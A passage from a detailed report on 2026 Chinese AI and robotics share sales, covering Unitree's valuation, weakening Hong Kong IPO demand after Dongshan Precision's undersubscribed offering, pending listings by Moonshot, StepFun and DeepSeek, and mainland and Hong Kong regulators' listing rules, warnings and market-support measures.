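| 10 November, close | 761.01 yuan | 505 | +405% | −31% |
| 1 December, close | about 746 yuan | 495 | +395% | −32% |

A lottery winner who paid 75,400 yuan for 500 shares and still held them on 1 December had shares worth about 373,000 yuan. Someone who bought 500 shares at the opening price paid 550,000 yuan and was down about 177,000 by then. A lottery winner who sold 500 shares at the opening price did best, with a profit of 474,600 yuan.

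### The price up to December

The shares fell more than 18% on their second day of trading and closed at 603.08 yuan on the fourth, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026). They kept falling until mid-October, then doubled in eighteen trading days. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026) links the recovery to a broader rally in robot shares and to encouraging news, including that Apple researchers had tested a control system for humanoids on Unitree's G1 and reported a 91% success rate over 360 trials in unfamiliar surroundings.

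The shares were just as volatile in November. They fell 22%, from 761 yuan on the 10th to about 590 by the 20th. On the 23rd they rose by the daily limit of 20%, to 708 yuan, as the government published a plan to promote robots in elderly care and the wider market recovered from a selloff. *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the analyst Ma Jihua, who thought the rise reflected real technical progress but also short-term speculation. By the end of the month the shares were at about 811 yuan, 37% above their price on the 20th, though nothing in the robot business had changed nearly as much over those three weeks.

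### The case for a high valuation

Unitree's growth is the best argument for its price. Revenue rose more than tenfold in two years, then another 56% in the first nine months of 2026, to 1.82 billion yuan. Growth sped up during the year, from 49% in the first half to 70% in the third quarter.

Unitree is also profitable in an industry where few companies are. Gordon notes that UBTech lost $104 million in 2025 and that the American developers Boston Dynamics and Figure AI are unprofitable too. Unitree's core business had a gross margin of 60%, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026). That is high for a manufacturer, probably partly because Unitree makes parts in-house.

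If humanoid robots become a large industry, Chinese companies are well placed to supply it. They accounted for 97% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global cited by Gordon. Until more of these companies list in Shanghai, Unitree is the only humanoid specialist available to mainland investors. This scarcity helps explain why they paid so much for its shares, but it will end when competitors go public.

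### The case against it

*Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) cites media calculations that Unitree was trading at about 877 times its 2025 profit on 26 August, with the shares at 591.53 yuan. Excluding one-off items, the ratio is about 405, still more than ten times the machinery average. Most machinery makers grow slowly, so that average is a harsh standard for a company growing this fast.

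On 1 December Unitree was worth about 302 billion yuan, nearly 650 times its annualized nine-month profit excluding one-off items. If the share price stayed flat, profit would have to grow about seventeenfold to bring that ratio down to the machinery average. At 56% a year, the rate at which revenue grew, that would take more than six years.

Excluding one-off items, Unitree's profit fell 18.8% in the first nine months, to 349 million yuan. Reported profit rose 270%, but only because the charge for staff shares had reduced the figure a year earlier. Research spending almost tripled over the same period, to 263 million yuan, according to 东方财富网. That increase was about twice as large as the fall in profit, so the decline looks more like a result of investment than a sign of a weakening business. Share buyers are still relying on products that Unitree has yet to sell.

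Unitree also looks expensive next to the chip designer Moore Threads. In early December, Moore Threads was worth about 29 times its annualized revenue, which had more than quadrupled in a year. Unitree was worth about 124 times revenue and was growing much more slowly.

China's dominance in humanoid robots doesn't guarantee that Unitree will dominate. By the first half of 2026, its Shanghai rival Agibot had overtaken it in humanoid shipments and was preparing to list in Hong Kong. Unitree ranked only fourth in industrial four-legged robots, according to 虎嗅网's *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (2026).

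Demand outside the laboratory is also largely untested. More than 70% of Unitree's humanoids go to research and academic institutions, which buy them to study what the robots can do. Apple's experiment with the G1 is good evidence of its standing with those customers, but little evidence of how many factories or households will buy one. Wang told a business summit in November that getting robots to handle unfamiliar tasks without extra training was still among the industry's biggest problems, though he thought a turning point was near.

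Unitree's foreign sales, which made up 44% of its revenue in 2025, face new restrictions from the US and China. In July the US communications regulator barred new models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain high-performance legged robots would need a licence from 29 December. The Chinese rule covers four-legged robots that meet any of several thresholds, such as a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour or a range of 15 kilometres. It exempts most humanoids. 第一财经 reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that industrial four-legged robots, the products most likely to need licences, would bring in about 10% of Unitree's 2026 revenue.

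The shares fell 8% the next day in response to a licensing rule that mainly affected a tenth of the company's sales. The fall cut its market value by about 26 billion yuan, roughly eleven times its total annualized revenue.

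## Dongshan Precision and the fall in demand in autumn

In August, 9.78 million accounts entered the lottery for Unitree's shares in Shanghai. Eleven weeks later, in late October, Suzhou Dongshan Precision raised HK$9.88 billion (about $1.3 billion) by selling shares in Hong Kong. The company is a large AI supplier that makes printed circuit boards, and its shares already traded in Shenzhen. Retail investors ordered only 52% of the Hong Kong shares it had initially set aside for them.

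Investors had been eager to buy into the same industry in June. Chen (2026), in *Chinese PCB maker CFMEE tops 1,000-times oversubscription in Hong Kong IPO*, reported that retail investors ordered more than 1,000 times the shares on offer in a Hefei company that makes equipment for producing circuit boards. Dongshan planned to spend 64.5% of the proceeds on production lines, mainly for advanced circuit boards and for optical modules, the devices that Innolight makes.

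### Dongshan's allotment results

Dongshan received 4,484 valid retail applications and filled all of them in full, according to 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨東山精密公開發售認購不足額* (2026). One applicant asked for and received 600,000 shares, a tenth of everything that retail investors took. That applicant had to put up HK$56.85 million, which implies a maximum price of about HK$94 a share. The final price was HK$86.80, roughly 7% lower.

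The shares that retail investors didn't want went to institutions, the reverse of a clawback. The public portion shrank from 10% of the offering to 5.19%, or 5.9 million shares. Institutions ordered 2.17 times their portion, compared with 9.46 times for Luxshare in July. Twenty cornerstone investors, including Alibaba, took about half of the offering. They had committed before the public sale opened, so their purchases didn't show how strong demand was by the end of it.

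财联社's *东山精密香港发售认购倍数创近21个月新低 携“AI光环”仍遭散户弃购* (2026) describes the retail multiple as the lowest in Hong Kong since February 2025. The shares fell in the grey market on 27 October. On 28 October, their first day on the exchange, they were down more than 5% at one point and closed slightly below the offer price.

Dongshan had offered a much larger discount than the other companies with mainland listings. Its offer price was more than 30% below its Shenzhen share price, compared with 12% for Luxshare and 19% for Innolight. Buyers would have gained over 43% if the new shares had risen to the mainland price, but few people seem to have expected that. The gap between H-shares and A-shares was widening across the market that autumn, so a discount that would have looked generous in July was less attractive by then.

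| | Momenta | Luxshare | Dongshan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 July | 9 July | 28 October |
| Retail applicants | nearly 210,000 | 47,308 | 4,484 |
| Average application | HK$1.16 million | HK$194,000 | HK$114,000 |
| Initial public portion | HK$589 million | HK$2.43 billion | HK$988 million |
| Retail subscription multiple | 414 | 3.78 | 0.52 |

Luxshare is the fairer comparison because it was also an electronics supplier with shares in Shenzhen. Dongshan had less than a tenth as many applicants as Luxshare, whereas the gap between Momenta and Luxshare had come mostly from larger applications and a smaller supply of shares.

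Those who did apply also seem to have borrowed much less. Dongshan's average application was about a tenth of Momenta's, and close to the HK$116,000 in cash that a Momenta applicant needed to borrow the rest. Applying with borrowed money is safe only while applicants expect a tiny allotment. Once they expect a low subscription multiple, and so a larger allotment, they cut their applications to what they want to own, and the multiple drops further. Borrowing therefore exaggerated both the earlier rise in demand and the fall.

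### Why applicants lost interest

Investors had usually applied for shares to make a quick profit, but by the autumn their odds of making one were poor. Of the 85 companies that listed in Hong Kong in the first half of the year, only 12 closed below their offer prices on the first day. From July to 23 October, 16 out of 33 did, according to 华尔街见闻's *发行频繁推迟，港股IPO开始“临门刹车”* (2026). By 11 November, 27 of the 37 companies that had listed since July were trading below their offer prices, and some had lost about 70%.

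In 证券时报's *港股IPO“减速换挡”案例增多 定价、资金与预期酝酿再平衡* (2026), Lai Yeye, chief strategist at SPDB International, gave three reasons for the fall in demand. Lock-ups on HK$398.6 billion of shares ended in September, more than in any other month of the year. Too many companies had listed around the middle of the year, which spread investors' money thinly. Companies were still basing offer prices on the first half's high valuations, even though rising interest rates abroad and new doubts about AI had pushed down the prices of comparable listed shares.

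The shares leaving lock-up in September were worth almost twice what all Hong Kong IPOs raised in the first half. That value is an upper limit on the selling, since many holders keep their shares, as Z.ai's cornerstone investors apparently did in July. The pricing explanation has more direct support. If investors can buy shares in an established competitor for less, they have little reason to apply for the newcomer's at the old price.

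Lowering the price did not always help. Beijing TRT Healthcare, a traditional-medicine business, postponed a March listing priced at HK$7.30 to HK$8.30 a share. In July it sold its shares at HK$5.50, a quarter below the bottom of the earlier range, and they still closed 39% lower on the first day.

### Postponed sales and a few successes

From September, some companies postponed their listings after opening their share sales to investors. 证券时报's *港股延迟上市再“+1”！企业等待更合适上市窗口* (2026) lists four: a financial software company, a tourist-boat operator, the industrial robot maker Weiyi Zhizao and a drug developer. Weiyi postponed three days before it was due to start trading. It had hoped to raise about HK$800 million and had found one cornerstone investor, which committed HK$15.7 million. At least six companies with mainland shares also cancelled or suspended plans for Hong Kong listings, including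 the electronics maker Goertek, which had wanted to list a subsidiary there.

The operator of tourist boats on Slender West Lake in Yangzhou called off its share sale on 20 October, even though orders placed with borrowed money had exceeded 3,000 times the shares on offer. It was trying to raise at most HK$227 million, so the public portion was tiny and a large multiple required little money. Yongkang's offering in July also drew one of the season's highest multiples without leading to a listing.

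Chip companies, which had drawn huge orders for their public shares in January, now drew far fewer. In early November, orders placed with borrowed money came to 1.74 times the public shares at the chip designer Denglin and 8.52 times at Xinde Semiconductor. Brokers reported these figures before the final allotment, so they aren't strictly comparable with Biren's final multiple of more than 2,300, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

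Adaspace, which makes satellites equipped with AI and sells satellite data, went ahead with a smaller sale. It priced its shares at HK$24.90, the bottom of a range that reached HK$33.20, and raised HK$750 million instead of the HK$1 billion possible at the top. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026) reports that retail investors applied for 3.43 times the shares available to them, and institutions for 1.79 times. On 13 November the shares opened at HK$24.44 and last traded at HK$24.60, 1.2% below the offer price, while the Hang Seng Index of large Hong Kong shares was down 0.5%. The debut was weak, but the low offer price probably helped limit the fall.

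Retail investors no longer applied for nearly every new listing, but they still speculated on a few. Investors used borrowed money to order 649 times the number of shares that Yuanxin, a supplier of battery storage systems, offered to the public. Its shares closed 59% above the offer price on 9 November. Youdi Robotics and Huanchuang Technology, which also listed after the start of September, gained 154% and 266% on their first days.

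### The market's fall from October

Dongshan sold its shares while technology stocks were swinging sharply around the world and investors were asking how long companies could keep up AI spending. Moonshot's new model also hurt the Hong Kong shares of Z.ai and MiniMax in October, and Biren's second placing added to the supply of its shares there. On 3 November, another fall in AI hardware shares took CXMT to its lowest close in Shanghai.

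The Hang Seng Index entered a bear market on 20 November, usually defined as a fall of at least 20% from a recent high. It lost 430 points that day and 1,226 over the week, closing at 22,410, its lowest level in a year and a half. Now財經's *【港股技術「見熊」】恒指全周跌1226點 自年初高位回落20%* also reports a two-year low for Hong Kong's technology index. Shares in the games company NetEase fell 17% and those in the video platform Kuaishou fell 11% because of disappointing results. MiniMax closed almost 11% lower after briefly trading below HK$100, about 40% under its offer price.

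The American AI developer Anthropic had made its stock market debut in New York the night before. Its shares rose, but this did not lift AI shares in Hong Kong. China Money Network reported that some investors thought the listing was drawing money away from the city. That is plausible for international funds, which can choose between the two markets, and for Hong Kong residents with access to American shares. It applies much less to mainland residents, because of currency controls. Mainland investors bought a net HK$11.8 billion of Hong Kong shares through Stock Connect that day, their fourth day of net buying in a row.

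Anthropic also listed too late to have started the decline. First-day losses had become common in July, and retail multiples had dropped to single digits at many companies in September and October. Its listing may have worsened the decline in November.

Ann Yu, who runs the Hong Kong investment firm Jadewell Family Office, said her clients had become worried or frustrated about Hong Kong IPOs after the summer correction, and that the firm had avoided such offerings since then. Professional investors were thus also pulling back well before the index entered a bear market.

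### Eight of the ten largest below their offer prices

By late November, eight of the ten Hong Kong IPOs that had raised more than $1 billion in 2026 were trading below their offer prices. Zhongji Innolight, the largest, was down about 39% (Moneycontrol Hindi, *100 लगाए, 61 बचे!* ["100 invested, 61 left"], 2026), and Luxshare was down 21%.

Montage Technology was the clear exception, trading 44% above its offer price. Montage designs chips that manage the flow of data between a server's processors and its memory. The memory shortage that made CXMT so profitable may have supported Montage's shares. But Innolight's customers were also spending heavily on AI data centres, and that didn't protect investors who had bought its shares at a high price.

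The tally uses prices from one date, just after a rally. On Friday 27 November China's cabinet promised to support the market, and shares rose quickly. Even after that, the Hang Seng was down 11.5% for the year, so some of the losses on new shares reflected the wider market's fall. The two largest losses named above were much bigger than the index's, although both companies listed in July, when the index stood at a different level.

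Large, already-listed companies had also disappointed buyers. Alibaba's shares had fallen more than 22% since it sold $10.2 billion of new stock in August. Companies had nevertheless raised $98.1 billion in Hong Kong during the year through IPOs, placings and sales of large blocks of shares, the most since 2021. Maxence Visseau, chief investment officer of Arkevium Capital in Dubai, said companies had rushed to sell shares while AI was in fashion and had priced them for the peak of the cycle.

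### Demand in Shanghai

The July crash did not drive applicants out of Shanghai's lotteries: Unitree attracted more accounts in August than CXMT had in July.

It is less clear how many people applied for Shanghai's smaller IPOs in October and November, but their incentives had changed far less than in Hong Kong, where applicants had recently lost money. Applying in Shanghai was free, so the lottery would lose its appeal only if people expected new shares to fall below their offer prices. In early December, CXMT and Unitree, whose lotteries were Shanghai's most prominent of the summer, were both still trading at more than four times their offer prices, and the lottery winners had made large profits.

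Falling share prices can still reduce applications in Shanghai, because the number of entries an investor gets depends on the value of their existing holdings. This has little effect in small sales, where most accounts reach the entry limit anyway.

Demand for shares that had already listed was mixed in the autumn. CXMT's shares sank despite record profits, while Unitree's recovered strongly from their October low. Buyers in Shanghai had become choosier about some AI shares but had not abandoned them all.

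### Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek

Much of the anticipation in July was about three AI model developers that had not yet listed. None had a firm listing date in the most recent reports.

| Company | Planned exchange | Latest reported valuation | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Hong Kong | $50 billion | Filed confidentially by early September; listing planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
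| StepFun | Hong Kong | up to $12 billion, proposed by investors | Preparing to list, as of August |
| DeepSeek | Shanghai's STAR Market | about $74 billion, sought in a funding round | Raising private money, as of August |

Moonshot had come furthest. In July it told investors that it could list in Hong Kong in as little as six months, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). It first had to deal with an offshore holding company it had used to raise dollars from foreign investors. It moved its legal home to mainland China and brought in state-backed shareholders to win regulators' approval. In August, people close to the company disagreed about whether it could list by the end of the year, according to *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026).

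Moonshot then filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, aiming to raise about $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A confidential filing lets the exchange begin its review while the company's accounts stay private. By 6 October Moonshot had reportedly completed its last private funding round and was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to 香港商報's *【新股最前線】月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資 估值500億美元 擬明年首季來港上市* (2026). That timing is within the range it gave investors in August and only slightly later than its July estimate, so Moonshot does not belong among the companies that abandoned their share sales in the autumn.

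Moonshot's valuation is a bigger problem than its timetable. Private investors valued the company at just over $30 billion in July and $50 billion by October. Z.ai's market value was still above $50 billion in early September, but by 24 November its shares had fallen enough to reduce that to about $19 billion, based on the number of shares it had in July. Z.ai's value fell partly because Moonshot's models had weakened its position. But people considering Moonshot's IPO could now buy shares in a listed competitor at a much lower valuation.

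Moonshot's revenue was growing quickly. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscription and usage income over a full year, reached $300 million in June. At $50 billion, the company was worth about 167 times that figure, while Z.ai was worth roughly 67 times its annualized first-half revenue in late November. If Moonshot's revenue keeps rising, its ratio will be lower by the time it lists, but its latest private investors still need public buyers to accept a much higher ratio than Z.ai's.

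StepFun had also dismantled its offshore structure, and closed a funding round of more than $2 billion in May. DeepSeek was earlier in the process. It had first taken outside money that summer, raising $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, and by early August it was seeking almost $8 billion more, according to DealStreetAsia. With that much private capital available, it had little need to hurry.

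Sean Xiang of the investment firm Hermitage Capital told DealStreetAsia in August that he expected good conditions for AI listings to last another six months. Conditions in Hong Kong deteriorated within weeks. Liang Youting of the accounting body CPA Australia now considers early 2027 the time to watch, because many institutions set new budgets in January after a cautious end to the year. Hundreds of companies are still waiting to list. "I think the pipeline will still be there, but the pricing won't," said Visseau, who expects investors to demand larger discounts and some companies to wait rather than accept them.

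## What regulators said and did

In June 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission opened a STAR Market listing route to AI model developers that were not yet profitable. On the same day its chairman, Wu Qing, promised to punish companies that used talk of technology to push up their share prices. When technology shares plunged in July, state-backed investors bought shares to support the market. In November, after another long fall, China's cabinet called for more support of this kind.

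### Shanghai's rules for AI model developers

A company can join the STAR Market by meeting any one of several sets of conditions. Most require profits or substantial revenue, but the fifth instead requires a high expected market value and proof of progress in research. Drug developers had been its main users. Wu extended it to AI on 17 June at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

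The CSRC had announced the idea a year earlier, along with a separate STAR Market tier for unprofitable companies, 鉅亨網 reported at the time. The Shanghai Stock Exchange moved the 32 unprofitable companies already on the board into this tier that July, and new ones join it on the day they list (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025).

The exchange still needed a way to measure an AI developer's progress. A drug developer can show that the authorities have let its drug into mid-stage clinical trials, but nobody licenses AI research in comparable stages. The exchange published its answer on the day of Wu's speech, in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, or Guideline No. 10. A developer that uses the fifth standard needs:

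- an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan ($591 million), a condition of the standard itself, as Shen (2026), in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, explains
- a main business in developing its own large AI models, or in services or applications based on them
- a technological lead, judged partly by its models' rankings in major evaluations over the past year
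- at least one model that it has released and that customers already use on a large scale
- the government approvals that its products require
- a clear plan for earning money from its models

The company must also describe the risk that its research or business plan will fail. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's drafting notes (*起草说明*) add that reviewers will give weight to investments by experienced professional investors.

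The value test excludes few of the well-known developers. At its Hong Kong offer price, Z.ai was already worth more than ten times the minimum. More companies pass the test during a boom, because the expected value depends on the offer price and rises when investors are enthusiastic.

The product test therefore matters more. A company can support its case with its number of users, the volume of requests to its models or its download rankings, but the guideline sets no minimums, so the exchange's reviewers have to decide how much use is enough. Large-scale use is better evidence of demand than of viability, although Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines* (2026) calls it strong evidence that a model's business is viable. Z.ai's models had plenty of users in the first half of 2026, and the company still lost more than twice its revenue.

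Brokers welcomed the change. Peng Zhaohui of Ping An Securities told China Securities Journal that model developers spend heavily on research and become profitable late, so a listing test based on profits doesn't suit them. Li Qiusuo of the investment bank CICC pointed out that China had few listed AI companies for investors to buy, although it was among the leading countries in the field. Both arguments are reasonable, but brokers also earn fees when companies list.

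At most, the guideline's announcement encouraged investors to expect more AI listings. It did not cause the rush for shares that summer. CXMT makes chips and Unitree makes robots, so the guideline did not apply to them. Moore Threads and MetaX had listed half a year earlier, and Z.ai and MiniMax were already trading in Hong Kong. The guideline could benefit companies like DeepSeek, which was planning a STAR Market listing.

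### Routes in Shenzhen and Hong Kong

The CSRC also loosened the rules of ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies. In June 2025 Wu announced that ChiNext would start using its third listing standard, which admits companies without profits. The Shenzhen exchange's 2020 version of the standard required an expected market value of at least 5 billion yuan and annual revenue of at least 300 million yuan. A developer with a popular model and little revenue could therefore qualify in Shanghai but not in Shenzhen.

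In June 2026 Wu promised further reform of ChiNext, with more support for new kinds of consumer business and modern services, 中国证券报 reported. The STAR Market was to list more companies in quantum technology, biological manufacturing and robotics. This division left most of the AI companies to list in Shanghai.

Hong Kong had opened its own route for specialist technology companies, Chapter 18C, in March 2023. In September 2024 the exchange temporarily lowered the minimum market value to HK$4 billion for companies with annual revenue of at least HK$250 million, and to HK$8 billion for companies with less revenue. Shanghai's minimum is about HK$4.6 billion, so a company with almost no revenue needs a much higher valuation to list in Hong Kong.

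Biren, Z.ai and MiniMax all used Chapter 18C, as did Iluvatar CoreX, another chip designer that listed in January. Ng (2026), in *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules*, counts five listings under the chapter in all of 2025, while KPMG counts thirteen in the first half of 2026. Another 14 companies filed public applications between the end of April and late June.

### Warnings and penalties on the mainland

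In the speech that opened the STAR Market to AI developers, Wu said the CSRC would strictly punish market manipulation, insider trading, and companies that invoked technology to associate themselves with popular themes. 东方财富网 also reported that he promised guidance on the use of AI in the markets, aimed at illegal stock tips and AI-generated rumours.

Mainland AI shares had by then risen nearly 30% in 2026, compared with about 6% for the CSI 300, according to Inside Telecom's *Beijing Vows to Punish AI Stock Hype* (2026). State media had reported that executives and large shareholders of chipmakers were hurrying to sell. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Inside Telecom that Beijing was worried about companies exaggerating their "AI story" and about fake videos of public figures recommending shares.

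Regulators acted on several cases that spring and summer. An article from the newspaper 经济参考报, which 证券时报 carried on 30 June, describes five of them:

| Company | What it told investors | What regulators found or it admitted | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETC Digital | A subsidiary had a fully domestic product for satellite internet | The business brought in under 0.1% of revenue | Proposed fines of 2 million yuan for the company and 1 million for its former board secretary |
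| Vital New Material | It had business in optical modules and advanced chip packaging | Each brought in under 1% of revenue | Letter from the Shenzhen exchange |
| Meihu | It had a robotics order worth 943 million yuan | The order was for robot-dog parts, and the sum was the highest estimate | Formal warning to the company and its former chairman |
| Suqian Unitech | It would enter a new semiconductor-materials business with a partner | The partner was a holding company with no operations | Warning letter |
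| China High-Tech Group | It had set up subsidiaries in fields including chip packaging and testing | It had no semiconductor business in operation | Letter asking for an explanation |

Vital's shares rose 157% between 24 April and 4 June, the day the Shenzhen exchange sent its letter, and the company took three more days to reply that the fashionable products contributed little to its sales. Suqian Unitech's shares rose by the daily limit four times in a row, a gain of 46% at 10% a day, before the warning letter came. Anyone who sold in the meantime kept the profit, so a letter or a fine of a few million yuan is a weak deterrent.

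Pan Helin, the industry-ministry adviser who had commented on Z.ai's fall, doubted that regulators could find most of this hype, because a company can have seemingly unconnected people promote a theme on social media. He suggested class-action lawsuits, rewards for informants and letting hedge funds bet against exaggerated claims.

All five companies had been on the market for some time, and none was among the prominent AI listings of 2025 and 2026. Their offence was to claim a connection to a technology when they had almost none. Unitree, by contrast, does make robots, and CXMT makes memory chips. Both published warnings about their offer prices before investors applied, and Moore Threads published one about its losses while its shares were soaring. Rules against false claims do not protect investors who know the important facts about a company and still pay too much for its shares, as someone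 who bought Unitree at 1,100 yuan may have done.

### Hong Kong's warning to the banks

Hong Kong's SFC focused on the banks that prepare IPOs. Every company that lists in the city must appoint a sponsor, a licensed firm that examines the business, helps write the prospectus and answers regulators' questions. Sponsors had a heavy workload, with more than 460 new applications in 2025 and more than 420 active in late January 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *SFC Issues Stern Warning to IPO Sponsors Amid Surge in Listing Applications*.

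On 30 January the SFC published a circular about the quality of IPO sponsors' work. Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Directs IPO Sponsors* (2026), which reproduces the SFC's press release, lists seriously deficient draft prospectuses, sponsors who seemed not to understand the companies they represented, and staff who had not passed the required examination. Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, blamed the firms' "eager pursuit of deal volume". The SFC and the exchange had already written to 13 sponsors in December and had suspended their review of 16 applications by the end of the year.

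The circular gave those 13 firms three months to review their own work. It also requires a firm to give the SFC a corrective plan if any of its sponsor principals, the senior staff who supervise IPOs, is working on six or more active listings. The press release does not forbid a sixth listing outright. In *Sponsors under scrutiny in Hong Kong's soaring IPO market*, the law firm Reed Smith interprets the circular as a practical limit of five, because the SFC will accept more only in exceptional circumstances. Firms whose work stays poor can face a cap on the number of listings they handle.

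These measures could improve a prospectus but did little to shorten the queue of applications. The 16 suspended applications made up less than 4% of those active in January, and KPMG still counted 443 public applications in late June.

Biren, Z.ai and MiniMax had listed in the weeks before the circular, so any benefit went to investors in later listings. Even in those, a good prospectus could not have prevented the losses of the summer and autumn. Luxshare and Zhongji Innolight were large companies with years of published accounts, and their buyers lost money because they paid too much.

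The January press release does not mention the borrowed money that inflated Hong Kong's subscription multiples. Brokers made those loans, so a limit on sponsors' caseloads did not affect the loans.

### State purchases in July

At its annual conference in January, the CSRC made market stability a core aim for 2026 and promised to "resolutely prevent sharp fluctuations", according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator stresses market stability in 2026 work plan* (2026). The fall in technology shares in July made that promise harder to keep.

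The "national team" is Chinese investors' name for the state-backed institutions that buy shares when the market falls. Its best-known members are Central Huijin Investment, which holds the state's stakes in large banks, and China Securities Finance. They often buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold all the shares in an index and trade like a single share. ETFs in which the national team has large holdings took in a net 85 billion yuan between 13 and 17 July, according to Caixin's *国家队重仓ETF上周资金净流入850亿元* (2026). This suggests state buying, but some of the money may have come from other investors, who can also buy these funds.

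Two other state firms, China Reform and China Chengtong, announced on Sunday 19 July that they would keep adding to their holdings in companies that the central government controls (People's Daily, *Chinese state-owned capital operation firms announce share purchase plans*, 2026). The sum was about 60 billion yuan. Chi and Ma (2026), in *China’s ‘national team’ injects 60 billion yuan to support A-shares*, explain that the money came through a lending scheme that dates from October 2024. The central bank lends to commercial banks, which lend the money on to companies and large shareholders to buy shares.

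Wu met investors in Beijing the next day and promised to do his best to prevent market risks. By Tuesday, at least 15 listed companies controlled by the central government had announced share buybacks, share purchases by their shareholders, or dividends, according to People's Daily's *Financial associations, companies vow support for China's A-share market* (2026).

Little of the 60 billion yuan can have gone to the new AI companies, because the two firms were buying shares in established state enterprises. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing steps in to stem China’s stock market decline*, put the purchases at $8.9 billion, which was less than 5% of the average daily value of A-shares traded in Shanghai that month. The ETF purchases were better targeted, because some of the funds that Caixin names track the STAR Market and ChiNext, where losses were heaviest. But an index fund doesn't normally hold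 a company until it joins the index, so newcomers such as CXMT did not get this support.

CXMT's lottery winners and institutional buyers paid for their shares on Monday 20 July, the day Wu met investors. During the 2015 crash, the CSRC suspended IPOs to keep money in the market. This time it let the largest sale of the year go ahead and relied on state buying.

### Autumn measures and the November meeting

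Technology shares fell again in October and November, and the official response grew.

| Period in 2026 | Kind of support | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 July | Net inflow to ETFs that the national team favours | 85 billion yuan |
| Around 20 July | Purchases by China Reform and China Chengtong | about 60 billion yuan |
| Early October to late November | Buybacks by listed companies and purchases by their shareholders | nearly 60 billion yuan |
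| Early October to late November | Net inflow to all equity ETFs | nearly 800 billion yuan |

The autumn figures come from Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). The 800 billion yuan is about eight times what companies raised in Shanghai IPOs from January to July. It averages about 22 billion yuan per trading day, compared with 17 billion in the July week. The two ETF figures cover different groups of funds, and Xinhua doesn't say how much of the autumn money came from the state. It reports that mutual funds, insurers and pension funds were also net buyers of A-shares.

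CXMT and Moore Threads were among the companies that announced buybacks. In a late November headline, 每日经济新闻 put the four largest state banks' credit for such purchases at more than 600 billion yuan, ten times what companies and shareholders had spent since early October. With that much credit available, a lack of money did not keep the buybacks small.

The authorities also made it easier for individuals to borrow. *China’s State Council meeting calls for greater role by ‘national team’* (Liu, 2026) reports a cut to 80% in the minimum margin requirement, the collateral investors must provide when they buy shares with a broker's money. The exchanges had raised it from 80% to 100% in January, during the boom. An investor with 100,000 yuan of collateral can now borrow 125,000 yuan, up from 100,000 under the stricter rule. The change may support prices for a while, but it also exposes more people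 to forced sales if shares fall again.

On Friday 27 November Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting, the second in a month at which China's cabinet gave instructions on the stock market. According to the official summary reproduced by 中国证券报, the cabinet called the market vital to economic development. It asked listed companies for more dividends and buybacks, and asked the national team to do more to stabilise prices. Central Huijin was to act even more like a stabilisation fund, with ample money available. The cabinet also wanted insurers and pension funds to invest more and demanded firm punishment for false accounts and for shareholders who break the rules on selling.

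Many headlines that day instead featured a promise to stop "pseudo-tech" companies from listing, which came from a statement accompanying the cabinet's text, not from the text itself. 中国证券报 attributes the statement only to "regulators", who said they would support good technology companies more precisely while keeping out pseudo-tech and companies that inflate their results to list. They also promised a centre for detecting accounting fraud, tighter control of share sales by controlling shareholders and strict enforcement of the rules for delisting failing companies.

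The regulators did not define pseudo-tech, and so far the term has no legal force of its own. It is compatible with the June guideline because a loss-making model developer can still list if it reports its losses honestly and does not invent users or revenue. In practice, the exchange reviewers who judge whether customers use a model on a large scale would also have to identify pseudo-tech companies.

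The government published the summary around noon, before the afternoon session, instead of after trading ended as usual. Yicai Global's *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures* (2026) reports that the Shanghai Composite, the broad index of the city's shares, closed 3.7% higher and the index of all STAR Market shares gained 14.2%. The CSRC had promised in January to prevent sharp fluctuations, but the government's statement contributed to this rise, one of the sharpest moves of the year.

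### Did official policy encourage speculation?

Easier listing rules did not start the rush in either city. Shanghai's AI guideline came after the rush had begun, and only five companies used Hong Kong's Chapter 18C in 2025. More than ten used it in the first half of 2026, after AI shares had become popular and without a comparable change in the rules.

The rules could still cause harm later, because companies with little revenue are hard to value and their shares attract people who are guessing. The STAR Market limits that harm through entry requirements for investors, which Hong Kong doesn't have. More listings would also help by ending the scarcity that helped push up Unitree's price.

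Officials defend the listing reforms mainly by arguing that strategic companies need capital. The exchange's drafting notes cite the five-year plan published in March, which calls for developing both general and specialised AI models, and state that developers urgently need the stock market's support. Tian Yun, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that a listing would give unprofitable AI companies large amounts of long-term funding.

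The argument is convincing for a company with losses as heavy as Z.ai's. It is weaker for CXMT and Unitree, which drew some of the biggest crowds and raised more than their projects required. DeepSeek raised billions of dollars from private investors without listing. If the aim was to get money to companies that lacked it, much of the public's enthusiasm went to other companies.

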